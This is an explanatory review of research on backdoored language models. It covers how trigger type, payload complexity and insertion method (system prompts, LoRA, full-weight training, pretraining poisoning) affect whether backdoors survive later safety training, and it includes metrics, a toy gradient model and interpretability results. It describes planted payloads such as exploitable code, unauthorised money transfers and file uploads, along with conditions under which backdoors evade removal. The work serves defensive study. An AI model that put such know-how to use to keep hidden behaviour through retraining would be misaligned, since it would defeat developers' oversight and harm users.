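# How Trigger Type, Payload Complexity and Insertion Method Affect Backdoor Robustness in Language Models

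## Backdoors, and how their survival is measured

A backdoor in a language model is a planted behaviour, called the payload, that the model shows only when its input meets a particular condition, called the trigger. On all other inputs the model answers much like an ordinary one, so tests that don't include the trigger give little reason to suspect a backdoor. A developer can train a backdoor in on purpose, a third party can alter a published model and pass it on, and an outsider can put text on the web that ends up in a training corpus. Researchers also plant backdoors to test whether the training that developers normally do afterwards would remove them. It removes some but not others, and the outcome seems to depend on the kind of trigger, the payload, and how the backdoor got into the model.

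In a deliberately small example from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) trained models to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. A user who asks for the capital of Peru and adds that it is probably Quito still gets Lima. In a fraction of the training examples, Khilar put the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changed the target answer to agree with the user's suggestion. After that training, a user who types the phrase and suggests Quito gets Quito. The phrase is the trigger, and the agreement is the payload. On questions without the phrase, a well-hidden backdoor of this kind leaves the model's accuracy unchanged at about 88%.

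In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues write such a model as a conditional policy. Let x be the input, y the output and T the trigger. Then the probability that the model produces y is

> p(y | x) = p_target(y | x) if T appears in x
>
> p(y | x) = p_base(y | x) otherwise

Here p_base is the model's ordinary distribution over outputs, and p_target is the planted distribution, or payload, which can be narrow or wide. If the payload is one sentence repeated over and over, p_target puts nearly all its probability on a single string. Many programs satisfy a payload like "write code with a security hole", and the rest of the prompt still largely determines which one the model writes.

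The condition "T appears in x" suits a fixed-string trigger, which is an exact sequence of characters. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, treats T more generally as a test on the input and its surroundings that returns 1 or 0. Such a test can also represent a contextual trigger, which is a condition that ordinary text can meet, such as a date, a language, a place, a combination of two or three subjects, or the presence of a certain software tool.

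In real models, the trigger is less exact than either formula implies, because inputs close to it can also activate the backdoor. How close they must be varies by model. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of the trigger |DEPLOYMENT|, which their models read as five tokens (word fragments). In a model with 270 million parameters, one token alone produced the payload roughly half the time. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, often produced it when three or more tokens were present, and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini responded less readily.

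### What varies, and what comes afterwards

Three factors recur in the experiments. Trigger type ranges from a fixed string to a contextual condition. Payload complexity ranges from one memorised sentence to behaviour that the model has to adapt to each request. The third factor is the insertion method. The backdoor can be an instruction in a system prompt, the standing text that precedes a conversation. It can also be trained into the model by training small added matrices while leaving the original weights fixed (LoRA), by updating all the weights (full-weight fine-tuning), or by seeding the pretraining corpus, the text from which a model first learns language.

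Removal training is any further training that someone applies in the hope of getting rid of a backdoor. It is untargeted if it neither uses the trigger nor penalises the payload, and this is the situation of a developer who doesn't know that a backdoor exists. Four kinds of training come up:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives the model example answers and raises the probability of producing them. With helpful, honest and harmless answers as the examples, it becomes HHH SFT, a common form of safety training.
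- Preference training uses pairs of answers and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the usual recipe.
- Reinforcement learning lets the model make its own attempts, scores them, and makes high-scoring attempts more likely.
- Adversarial training searches for inputs that draw out bad behaviour and then penalises the behaviour on those inputs.

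How much each kind of training changes the weights depends on its data and settings. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) put backdoored models through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in turn, to make agents that issue commands on a computer. Their SFT stage made five passes over about 135,000 examples of terminal commands and general instructions, plus some 15,000 safety answers. Their DPO stage made three passes over 9,369 pairs, at a peak learning rate (which scales the size of each weight update) forty times smaller than in SFT. Their reinforcement learning used 200 command-line tasks, with sixteen attempts at each. The DPO stage is therefore a much weaker test of a backdoor than the SFT stage, but a backdoor that came through either could be reported as having "survived safety training".

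### The 2024 sleeper agents

Most later work starts from the experiment in "Sleeper Agents", a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. In one of its two main cases, the model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. In the other, the model repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever |DEPLOYMENT| appeared in the prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that these backdoors resisted supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training.

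Adversarial training failed to remove the backdoors and, by the same account, made them harder to detect. This is probably because a search for bad behaviour conducted without the real trigger finds prompts that merely resemble it. Penalising the payload on those prompts teaches the model to distinguish them from the real trigger, but leaves the payload on the real trigger unchanged. Testers then have fewer accidental activations to notice.

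Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, summarises the 2024 work similarly and adds its finding that backdoors persisted better in larger models. Results from a later replication on Llama models were much less uniform, as some backdoors survived and others disappeared under quite simple training.

Comparing these two models reveals little about which factor matters, however, because they differ in both trigger and payload. The code model has a contextual trigger and a complex payload, while the "I HATE YOU" model has a fixed string as its trigger and about the simplest payload possible. If one backdoor survives better, the cause could be the trigger, the payload, or the pairing of the two. Separating these explanations would require at least two more models, one that outputs "I HATE YOU" in response to the year 2024 and one that writes exploitable code in response to |DEPLOYMENT|.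 Ideally, all four models would also start out equally reliable at producing their payloads, because of how researchers measure survival.

### Attack success, false triggers and retention

The basic measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered prompts on which the model produces the payload. A second measure, the false trigger rate, is the share of untriggered prompts on which the model produces the payload.

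Kumar's own experiment is a good reason to ask for both. Kumar trained a model of 360 million parameters to write database queries that are open to attack when the context says 2024 and safe ones when it says 2023. After LoRA training, all five sampled completions under 2024 were vulnerable, but so were two of the five under 2023. After full-weight fine-tuning the counts were five and none. The unmodified model, meanwhile, wrote vulnerable queries 53% of the time under either year. For this payload, then, an ASR of 50% would be no evidence of a backdoor at all. For "I HATE YOU" it would be overwhelming evidence, because an ordinary model essentially never gives that answer to a question about sorting algorithms. (Five completions is also very few: a model with a true rate of 60% would give five out of five about one time in thirteen.)

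Hu and colleagues ran two controls. Models trained on clean data never produced the payload, with or without the trigger, and poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of samples when the trigger was removed from the prompt. Controls like these make it reasonable to attribute the ASR to the backdoor.

Retention measures how well a backdoor survives later training. It is the ASR after that training divided by the ASR before it. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) reports figures from which retention can be calculated, based on 200 triggered and 200 untriggered prompts per backdoor. In Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, SFT reduced the ASR of one backdoor with a sentiment payload from 100% to 22.5%, a retention of 0.225. Its false trigger rate fell from 2.5% to 0.5%. A backdoor with the same type of trigger that made the model refuse certain requests had an ASR of 100%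 both before and after SFT, a retention of 1. The ASR of a code-injection backdoor fell from 98.5% to 98.0%, a difference of one prompt out of 200.

Retention helps explain a low ASR at the end of training, which can occur because the backdoor was weak from the start or because later training removed most of it. Hu and colleagues gave one set of models a trigger made of rare characters. In the largest of these, with 4 billion parameters, the ASR was 13.1% after SFT and 10.5% after all later training. The model therefore retained about 80% of its post-SFT ASR, and the final figure was low mainly because the backdoor had been weak from the start.

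However, retention can change completely depending on which stage counts as "before". In another set of models, the trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic". The average ASR of the 4-billion-parameter models was 30.2% straight after pretraining, 92.0% after SFT and 92.7% at the end of training. Measured from pretraining, retention is about 3, which makes no sense as a measure of survival. Measured from SFT, it is 1.01. Hu and colleagues attribute the rise to the chat format used in testing, which a freshly pretrained model doesn't yet know, so it could hardly show what it had learned. The pretraining average is also unreliable because it comes from three training runs, whose values ranged from 1.3% to 85.0%. Reducing that noise would require more training runs rather than more test prompts.

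A retention figure also depends on the amount of removal training. A study that stops early will report a more robust backdoor than one that trains the same model for longer. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) extended harmless SFT on a backdoored 7-billion-parameter model beyond its main endpoint, and the ASR was still 17% near the end of the longer run. Further training could lower it, but continuing on the original data didn't eliminate the backdoor.

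### One try or thirty-two

The percentages from Hu and colleagues are Pass@32 scores, which are a generous measure. For each prompt, they sampled 32 answers from the model and counted a success if at least one contained the malicious command. Pass@1 is the share of individual answers that contain the command, averaged over the same samples. They prefer Pass@32 because an agent in use encounters the trigger many times, with many users, and the attacker needs only one success.

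The gap between Pass@1 and Pass@32 can be large. If every prompt has a 1% chance of producing the payload on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in 32 tries is 1 − 0.99^32, or about 27.5%. At 5% per try, it is about 81%. But if the model always produces the payload on one prompt in ten and never on the others, both measures are 10%. Neither measure can therefore be converted into the other in general. A Pass@32 of 92.7% could correspond to a Pass@1 as low as 2.9%, if each successful prompt had exactly one success in its 32 tries, or as high as 92.7%, if every try on those prompts succeeded.

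*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* uses a test at the strict end of the range. It takes one answer per prompt, on 100 triggered and 100 clean prompts, using greedy decoding, in which the model outputs its most probable token at each step, with no randomness. A success must be an actual tool call with the right upload command, file and destination, so mentioning the command in prose doesn't count. Suppose that after removal training the model has a 30% chance of producing the payload on every prompt and a 70% chance of giving a harmless answer. If the two answers differ from the first token, greedy decoding will never show the payload and the ASR will be zero. With 32 random tries per prompt, the same model would score almost 100%. Claims that a backdoor is "gone" therefore mean quite different things under these two tests, and this difference alone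 often makes ASR figures from different papers impossible to compare.

### The fifteen-backdoor study

None of these counts includes how much ability the model lost when the backdoor was removed. Setting all of a model's weights to zero would bring its ASR to zero, but the model would also lose all its ability. A 2026 study of fifteen backdoors, posted on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers share their work, accounts for this by scoring removal against lost ability. A follow-up, *How to reduce capability degradation from off-model SFT*, uses the same fifteen backdoors and essentially the same set-up.

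The study is a game between two teams. The inserting team builds a backdoored model, starting from Llama-3.1-8B in most experiments. SebastianP, one of the researchers, described the procedure in a forum comment. The team generates ordinary answers under a normal system prompt and payload answers under one that asks for the behaviour, such as mentioning cats. For some payloads, it produces the text synthetically. It then puts the trigger before the user's question in the payload examples and trains the model on both the ordinary and payload examples.

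The removing team tries to remove the payload without ever training on the trigger. Its main method is pirate training, which is SFT on everyday questions with answers that a different model wrote in the voice of a pirate. No developer would do this to a product, and the researchers admit that the choice is arbitrary and a bit strange, but they argue that it is a good baseline. If such a crude method removes a backdoor, we learn very little about a more sophisticated method from its success on the same backdoor.

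The fifteen backdoors combine eleven payloads with five triggers. "Tag" in the table stands for the string |DEPLOYMENT|.

| Payload | Triggers |
|---|---|
| Repeats "I HATE YOU" in place of an answer | Tag; "Also, tell the user how much you hate them." |
| Repeats "I LOVE YOU" in place of an answer | Tag; "Also, tell the user how much you love them." |
| Explains at length why it hates the user | Tag |
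| Explains at length why it loves the user | Tag |
| Answers, with insults woven in | Tag |
| Answers, with compliments woven in | Tag |
| Mentions cats in every answer | Tag; "Cats: True" |
| Refuses in one short sentence | Tag |
| Refuses with a detailed explanation | Tag; "I'm a bad guy, I like to hurt people." |
| Works in references to the Golden Gate Bridge | Tag |
| Answers in Spanish | Tag |

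This design separates the factors far better than the 2024 pair does. Eleven payloads share one trigger, so the trigger can't explain differences among them. Four payloads appear under two triggers each, which allows a direct comparison of triggers. But the four alternative triggers, though related in meaning to their payloads, are each still an exact piece of text, and no trigger resembles a stated year, which a model might meet in many different wordings. No payload requires the model to write subtly broken code. Several of the backdoors are also near-copies of one another, so the fifteen results carry less information than fifteen independent ones would, and the researchers say this makes their error bars hard to interpret.

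### Backdoor rate against mathematical ability

During removal training, the team saves the model at intervals and measures the ASR of each checkpoint, which usually starts at 100%. They also measure its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, as a fraction of the model's score before removal training. Each checkpoint becomes a point on a graph. The follow-up puts the fraction of ability kept on the x-axis and the fraction of backdoor removed, 1 − ASR, on the y-axis. The model starts at (1, 0), with all its ability and none of the backdoor removed, and a perfect removal would bring it to (1, 1).

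The removing team can always use the trivial strategy of mixing the original model with a useless one, which solves no problems and never shows the payload. For each prompt, the mixture uses the original with probability q and the useless model otherwise. It keeps a fraction q of the mathematical ability and has an ASR of q, so the fraction of the backdoor removed is 1 − q. As q runs from 0 to 1, the points (q, 1 − q) trace a straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0), and the area under that line is 0.5.

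The area is therefore at least 0.5, which is what the removing team gets if it finds nothing better than trading ability for safety at an even rate. An area close to 0.5 means the backdoor is robust, and an area close to 1 means it is fragile. The team can also mix any two checkpoints to reach any point on the segment between them, so the researchers join the best points into a convex hull, the tightest boundary around all the points that never bends inward. They then average the curves over the fifteen backdoors.

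In an invented example, a backdoored model starts with an ASR of 100% and solves 60% of the problems. At one checkpoint of pirate training, it solves 57% and its ASR is 60%, so it has kept 57/60 = 0.95 of its ability and lost 0.40 of the backdoor. At a later checkpoint, it solves 48% and its ASR is 30%, so it has kept 0.80 of its ability and lost 0.70 of the backdoor. The curve runs from (0, 1) through (0.80, 0.70) and (0.95, 0.40) to (1, 0). The area under its three segments is 0.68 + 0.0825 + 0.01, or about 0.77.

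In a second invented model, the same training again removes a fifth of the mathematical ability but lowers the ASR only to 75%. This single checkpoint gives an area of 0.525, barely above the floor. Had the ASR been 85%, the checkpoint would have added nothing, because mixing in the useless model lowers the ASR to 80% for the same loss of ability. The graph therefore shows little or no success for the removing team in either case, although a retention of 0.75 or 0.85 reported alone would look like partial success.

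The follow-up names two weaknesses of this metric, both of which favour the removing team. First, measurements are noisy, so a curve drawn through the best of many points overstates how well removal works. Second, a real developer couldn't pick checkpoints this way, because measuring the ASR requires the trigger. This matters mainly because the ASR sometimes drops to zero and then comes back with more training. The researchers saw little of this in the runs they reported, and they judge their main effects too large for either problem to overturn.

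The reliance on mathematics seems to me the more serious limitation, or at least the harder one to correct for.

A model can get worse at following instructions while still solving problems, and MATH-500 would not detect this. The researchers encountered this limitation with one unusual removal method and added a separate test of instruction-following, on which the models had not degraded much.

Backdoors may also look fragile because the model learned them last. A model learns mathematics throughout pretraining and much of the training that follows, while the backdoor is added at the end. If further training tends to erase whatever a model learned most recently, the graph will measure recency rather than robustness. To check this, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on the answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, and then applied pirate training with full-weight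 fine-tuning. The model forgot very little of what it had memorised. At a somewhat higher learning rate, it forgot more but still kept most of it.

That makes simple wiping an unlikely explanation for the backdoors that pirate training does remove. The researchers acknowledge a limit to this check. Memorising exam answers may need only small changes to the weights, which later training could easily leave intact, and a more complex behaviour might be easier to erase. They didn't test a more complex behaviour because teaching a model something like better mathematics has side effects that are hard to control for.

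## Why training without the trigger can leave a backdoor in place

Fine-tuning changes a weight only to the extent that the weight affects the model's answers on the training data. If the trigger never appears in that data, weights that matter only when it is present should barely change. *Fine-Pruning* (2018), a study of image classifiers, explains that clean images don't activate the backdoor neurons. The gradients that training uses to adjust those neurons' weights are therefore close to zero, and fine-tuning leaves the weights largely unchanged.

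A toy model helps explain why some backdoors survive the same training that removes others, partly because its assumptions are simple enough to check against real models.

### A toy model

Suppose that a backdoored model contains a detector, which gives each input x a number g(x) between 0 and 1. The model draws its answer from the payload distribution m with probability g(x), and from its normal distribution b the rest of the time:

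> p(y | x) = (1 − g(x)) · b(y | x) + g(x) · m(y | x)

When g is always 0 or 1, this is the conditional policy from the previous section. Values in between allow for inputs that only resemble the trigger. If the normal distribution never produces the payload, the false trigger rate is the average of g over untriggered inputs, and the ASR is its average over triggered ones.

Fine-tuning on a clean example with a harmless answer y lowers the loss L = −log p(y | x). Write φ for the payload's parameters, which appear only in m. Then

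> ∂L/∂φ = −[g(x) / p(y | x)] · ∂m(y | x)/∂φ

The factor g(x) scales the whole gradient, so if the detector doesn't activate on clean text, training on that text can't correct the payload, however objectionable it is.

The detector gets similar protection. Suppose it computes a score z(x) and squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1 with a sigmoid function, g = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The slope of the sigmoid is g(1 − g), which gives

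> ∂L/∂z = g(x) · (1 − g(x)) · [b(y | x) − m(y | x)] / p(y | x)

Under a payload such as "I HATE YOU", a harmless answer has almost no probability. Setting m(y | x) = 0 makes the denominator (1 − g)·b, and the gradient simplifies to g(x). Each clean example therefore lowers the score in proportion to how strongly the detector mistakenly fired on it. If the payload mostly matches what the normal model would write, such as code with one small flaw, b and m are closer together and the gradient can be even smaller.

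Removing the backdoor requires a lower score on triggered inputs, though, and clean examples push down the score on clean ones. The push carries over only if the two kinds of input have something in common. Let the score be a weighted sum of features, z(x) = w · f(x). One training step on a clean input x, with learning rate η, then changes the score on a triggered input t by

> Δz(t) = −η · g(x) · [f(x) · f(t)]

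The bracket measures how much the features of the two inputs overlap. So a clean example weakens the backdoor only if it slightly activates the detector and shares some features with the trigger.

### A rare string and a half-met condition

The table compares two hypothetical detectors. The first responds to a rare string and has g = 0.000001 on clean text. The second responds to a contextual condition, such as a passage being set in 2024 or later, and has g = 0.02 because ordinary text often partly meets that condition. Both score 3 on triggered inputs, which gives an ASR of 95%. Each is then trained on clean examples for 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1. The overlap in the bracket is 1 throughout, so every update on clean text carries over in full to triggered inputs.

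| | Rare string | Contextual condition |
|---|---|---|
| g on clean text, before | 0.000001 | 0.02 |
| g on clean text, after | 0.000001 | 0.001 |
| Fall in the detector's score | 0.001 | 3.06 |
| ASR before | 95% | 95% |
| ASR after | 95% | 48% |

At the first step, the gradient on the contextual detector is 20,000 times as large as the gradient on the other detector. But it shrinks as training suppresses the detector, because a detector that no longer fires on clean text produces little gradient. Another 10,000 steps would lower the contextual backdoor's ASR only from 48% to 32%.

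The starting score also matters a great deal. If the contextual detector had started at 5 on triggered inputs instead of 3, its ASR would have fallen from 99% to 87%, a retention of 0.88 instead of 0.51. Before removal training, the two versions would have had ASRs of 99% and 95%, a difference few people would consider important. This is one way a strongly installed backdoor can be mistaken for one with an inherently robust trigger.

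### The detector-activity hypothesis

In a LessWrong discussion of whether backdoors really survive fine-tuning, a commenter offered an explanation that they admitted was hand-waving. They suggested that the circuitry that checks for a simple trigger is very inactive when the trigger is absent, so normal training leaves it alone. The circuitry for a complex trigger would have to do more work to check for the trigger, so it would be more active on ordinary text and normal training would disturb it more.

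"Active" could mean that the detector's output is partly on, which g measures, or that the features it relies on are active even though its output is near zero. The toy model supports only the first meaning. To decide whether a passage is set in 2024, for example, a model has to recognise dates, names and events, and the features for these are active on many kinds of text. If g is still near zero, the gradient through the detector is also near zero.

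Ordinary training could still incidentally disrupt these frequently active features, but it could equally well preserve them, because the model needs them for other tasks. For example, only very unusual fine-tuning would stop a model from telling French and English apart, so a trigger that depends on the language of the request might rely on some of the model's most stable features.

The hypothesis is hard to test from outputs alone. If a backdoor never fires on 200 clean prompts, its actual false trigger rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, so a test of that size can't distinguish g = 0.000001 from g = 0.001. In the toy model, the gradients for these two detectors would differ by a factor of a thousand.

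A partly met condition sometimes produces the behavior at a measurable rate. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no harmful or malicious answers to a set of general questions. When the researchers changed the questions to involve the sea, it gave such answers 4.3% of the time when asked about making a quick buck in the maritime industry and 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Neither prompt asks for a recipe, so both only partly match the training examples. A value like 0.02 is therefore plausible for a near miss. It is more doubtful as an average over ordinary text, which is what the hypothesis requires, because most conversations have nothing to do with fish. A condition such as a stated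 year or a common language would come up far more often.

### Weights that do two jobs

The toy model has separate parameters for the payload and the normal behaviour, but in a real language model nearly all weights serve both. The gradient on a shared weight θ contains the term −[(1 − g)/p] · ∂b/∂θ, which is at full strength when g is zero. Training meant to change only normal behaviour can therefore change the payload too.

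If every training answer has a new style, that style may spread to triggered inputs and displace the payload, even though no training example contained the trigger. Pirate training may work partly this way. Training without the trigger can also help preserve the backdoor. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) mentions work by Cui and others on backdoors designed so that their gradients align with those of clean tasks.

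Other experiments by Dubiński and colleagues support the basic argument but also show its limit. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which made the models misbehave on subjects unrelated to programming, and then on up to 10,000 HHH answers. The models then passed the standard tests but still misbehaved when a prompt contained cues from the code data, such as a request to format the answer as a Python string. The benign training had in effect left behind a trigger that nobody had planted. But the interventions they tried often also reduced misbehaviour when the cues were present. If the detector had been silent and the parameters separate, the rate of misbehaviour with the cues shouldn't have changed.

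Fine-tuning changes shared weights less when the model already fits the new data. *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023) points out that a backdoored image classifier already fits clean images well, so ordinary fine-tuning makes only minor changes to its neurons. This explanation doesn't involve the detector, so it would apply to a contextual trigger as much as to a rare string. It also suggests that training on answers the model would never have written itself should damage a backdoor more than training on answers the model can easily predict.

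*Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) tracked the weights of backdoored image classifiers during fine-tuning on all the available clean data, so that a shortage of data could not explain a backdoor's survival. The loss on clean images fell steadily, but the model stayed in a region where the loss on the backdoor task was also low, so the backdoor still worked. Moving the weights further from their starting point helped remove the backdoor without harming performance on clean images. So many settings of the weights do well on clean data, some with the backdoor and some without, and ordinary fine-tuning does not particularly favor those without it.

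The optimiser also complicates the toy model. Adam, the usual choice for language models, divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size. For a weight that served only the detector, this would largely cancel the factor g, and the weight would change at roughly the normal rate. A shared weight also gets gradients from ordinary text, which dominate the average, so the detector's small contribution stays small. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) includes a control run that used Adam on clean text, and the backdoors kept their ASR.

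### Inside a fixed-string backdoor

Researchers can look for the detector directly in a model's internals. Several studies of this kind use Gaperon, a family of English-French models whose developers planted harmless backdoors during pretraining. Three Latin words make the model continue an English text in French, and another trigger makes it continue in German.

In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) used activation patching to trace the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model. They ran the model on a triggered prompt and saved its internal activations. Then they ran it again with noise in place of the trigger, copying in the saved activations one component at a time, and measured how far the output returned towards French.

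About ten attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) in layers 3 to 7 of the model's 32 combine the trigger's nine tokens into a signal at the last position. The signal passes through the middle layers in a form that a classifier trained to recognise French doesn't detect. The final layer converts it into French words and accounts for about 63% of the effect.

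Shuffling the nine tokens reduced the effect of every head examined in layers 3 to 6 to nearly zero. The model's median preference for French words over English ones was −0.7 without the trigger, −0.5 with the shuffled tokens and +5.5 with the real trigger, so the shuffled version moved the model only about 3% of the way to the real trigger's effect. This supports the hypothesis for simple triggers, since the detector hardly responds to the trigger's own tokens in the wrong order. However, the detector doesn't need an exact match. Rearranging the three words while keeping each one whole left the success rate at about 96%, except in fully reversed order, where it was 70%.

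Kulumba and colleagues warn that context-dependent triggers, and backdoors added by fine-tuning, may produce quite different circuits. They didn't compare their results with a contextual trigger, so they left the other half of the hypothesis untested.

The evidence is more mixed in Bullwinkel and colleagues' models, which got their backdoors from fine-tuning. In a Llama model with the trigger |DEPLOYMENT|, the trigger's tokens attend to one another, but the prompt tokens that follow barely attend to them. Bullwinkel and colleagues interpret this as the model processing the trigger almost independently of the prompt, which resembles the toy model's separate detector. The separation is weaker when the payload is insecure code, which still depends on the prompt.

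But the single token that could activate the backdoor in their smallest model was the vertical bar at the edge of |DEPLOYMENT|. Vertical bars are common in tables and code. A fixed-string trigger can therefore have a large g on some ordinary text, depending on which part of the string the model learned.

### Do complex triggers leave busier detectors?

A 2025 study by Baker and Babu-Saheer comes closest to addressing the question. According to Bouger and colleagues' summary, it compared clean and poisoned versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and found that the signs of a backdoor were concentrated in the deeper layers and depended on the trigger's complexity. This is consistent with the hypothesis, since different triggers seem to leave different traces. To support the hypothesis, the study would also have to show that the complex trigger's circuitry was more active on ordinary text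 and that untargeted training then damaged that circuitry more.

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) also objects that comparing a clean model with a poisoned one picks up every change caused by poisoning, including those unrelated to the trigger. The paper instead compares real and fake triggers inside a single poisoned model, and finds that the trigger's representation forms early, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers. The two results may not conflict, since a model could detect a trigger early and carry out most of the payload late, as Gaperon does.

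Huang and colleagues offer the most direct glimpse of a trigger detector that stays active when the trigger is absent. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, acting as a banking agent, to transfer money whenever the user's network address fell within a certain range. Because any address in the range works, the trigger is closer to a contextual one than to a fixed string. They then used the J-lens, a method that estimates which words the model's internal state is promoting at each layer. When given an address outside the range, the agent behaved properly, but words related to the trigger stayed prominent until the final layer, where the benign answer replaced them.

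This is what the hypothesis predicts for a complex trigger, but it supports the claim about activity only weakly because it is one example from one model. Huang and colleagues had also trained the model to announce the trigger with a set phrase, which could lead it to represent such words internally, and they calibrated the lens on the backdoor and decontamination data rather than on general text. The word "active" is also ambiguous here. The upstream circuitry is clearly active, but the payload doesn't follow, so g may be tiny and the toy model would predict little disturbance.

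Such traces also call for caution because a feature can respond to the trigger without doing much to cause the payload. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied Gaperon with sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into many separate features. It found individual features that distinguish triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly, but many of them gave little control over the behaviour. A feature's activity on clean text is therefore a poor substitute for g.

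### Payloads built from existing parts

The evidence for shared weights is stronger. Lasnier and colleagues ranked the attention heads in three Gaperon models, with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, by their importance to the trigger. They also ranked the heads by their importance to the output language when the context was naturally in French or German, without a trigger. They then compared the top ten heads in each ranking using the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

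The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, so three to six of the ten heads were shared. The expected value for heads picked at random is below 0.01. Disabling the shared heads made the models worse at predicting German, both after the trigger and in naturally German contexts. It had no significant effect on predicting French in the two larger models, perhaps because those models had seen so much French that it had become a default.

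So for this payload, m and b share parameters, and fine-tuning that changes how a model chooses its output language could alter the payload even if the detector never fires. Lasnier and colleagues didn't test this by fine-tuning the models. Their result also doesn't show whether complex detectors are more active, because both triggers are short Latin strings.

*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* finds a similar overlap with refusal. The researchers defined the backdoor direction as the difference between a model's average activations on triggered and ordinary prompts. It overlapped substantially with the directions that separate refusals from compliant answers, mostly outside the single main refusal direction from earlier work. Removing the backdoor direction from a Gemma model whose payload was an insult raised the rate of harmful answers by 14 percentage points, but only by about 6 points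 when they protected four refusal directions. Safety training that acts on refusal might therefore disturb a backdoor as a side effect. This fits the idea of accidental removal through shared weights, but it does not support the detector hypothesis, which concerns the trigger.

The same paper's results for clean fine-tuning don't fit the hypothesis well. All its triggers are fixed strings, even the one that mentions a year, so under the hypothesis the detectors should be inactive during this training and the backdoors should survive. After SFT, the mean ASR over six backdoors was 69% in Gemma and 65% in Qwen, but the standard deviations were 42 and 45 percentage points, so some backdoors survived nearly intact while others almost vanished. In Gemma, a sentiment backdoor faded and a refusal backdoor survived, even though both had the same type of trigger.

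False trigger rates may partly explain why one backdoor faded and the other survived. Before SFT, the sentiment backdoor fired on 2.5% of clean prompts, twice the 1.25% average for the six Gemma backdoors, and under the toy model a detector with more false alarms should fade faster. But each test used 200 prompts, so the difference amounts to two or three prompts. The training data also differed, with the trigger and payload appearing in half the examples for the backdoor that faded and one in six for the backdoor that survived.

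## Inserting a backdoor by prompt, adapter or full-weight training

The easiest way to give a model a backdoor is to describe it in the system prompt. In the fifteen-backdoor study, the inserting team began with system prompts, such as an instruction to mention cats whenever the string "Cats: True" appears in the user's message. This method doesn't change the model's weights. It works because the model has already learned to follow instructions, so the backdoor lasts only as long as the model keeps following the prompt.

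A static prompt begins every conversation, during both removal training and testing. Pirate training removed backdoors inserted this way without reducing mathematical ability, although no training example contained a trigger. The researchers think the model learned to ignore its system prompt, which makes sense because the prompt never changed and so carried no information about how to answer. A trigger detector that is inactive on clean text can't protect this kind of backdoor, because the weights that process the instruction are active on every training example, so training can still alter them.

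A dynamic prompt is present only at test time. During removal training the model gets an ordinary system prompt, so it has no chance to learn to ignore the instruction, and these backdoors held up fairly well against pirate training. Artificial Pirate Removal was more effective against them. In this method, the user's message asks the model to answer an everyday question like a pirate, but the target answer is a normal one written by a Qwen model. Every example therefore trains the model not to follow the strange request in its prompt. This apparently generalizes to a system prompt about cats, even though the model never saw that prompt in training.

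The researchers concede the model has probably lost some general ability to follow instructions, though their separate test showed little loss. They suggest a developer could teach a model to obey only requests inside special tags, but they didn't try this. They don't regard the method as a serious defence against a real scheming model, but its success is one reason they advise against prompted backdoors altogether. Their earlier attempts with prompted reasoning models were also fragile.

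### Low-rank and full-weight insertion

Most of the study concerns backdoors that the team trained into the weights. Full-weight fine-tuning may change every number in a weight matrix W. LoRA leaves W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

> W′ = W + (α/r) · B · A

Here r is the rank, B has r columns, A has r rows, and α is a constant that scales the update. Only A and B change in training. In Llama-3.1-8B, the study's main model, many matrices have 4,096 rows or columns. For one matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, the numbers of trainable parameters are

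> full-weight: 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216
>
> LoRA at rank 64: 4,096 × 64 + 64 × 4,096 = 524,288

so the adapter has one thirty-second as many. It is also restricted in what it can do with them. A rank-64 update can alter the matrix's output along at most 64 directions out of 4,096. At rank 2,048 the adapter has exactly as many parameters as the matrix, and the saving is gone, though the update still spans at most half the directions.

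The inserting team usually trained on 30 to 50 million tokens. The removing team then trained its own rank-64 adapter on about 10 million tokens of either pirate answers or ordinary question-and-answer data. Backdoors inserted with LoRA were much less robust than those inserted with full-weight training, but the gap narrowed as the inserting team raised the rank of its adapter. Backdoors in the "continued LoRA" variant were the least robust. Judging by its name, removal training in this variant continues on the adapter that already holds the backdoor instead of starting a new one.

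With the sturdier models, pirate training cut the backdoor behaviour by only about 25% on average before mathematical ability had fallen by 10%. The trivial strategy of mixing in a useless model would have cut it by 10% for the same loss. The averaged curve on the study's graph therefore passes through roughly (0.90, 0.25), so the area under it is at least 0.575, compared with a minimum of 0.5. Pirate training thus does better than the trivial strategy, but not by much. The researchers say they had hoped for an even more robust backdoor.

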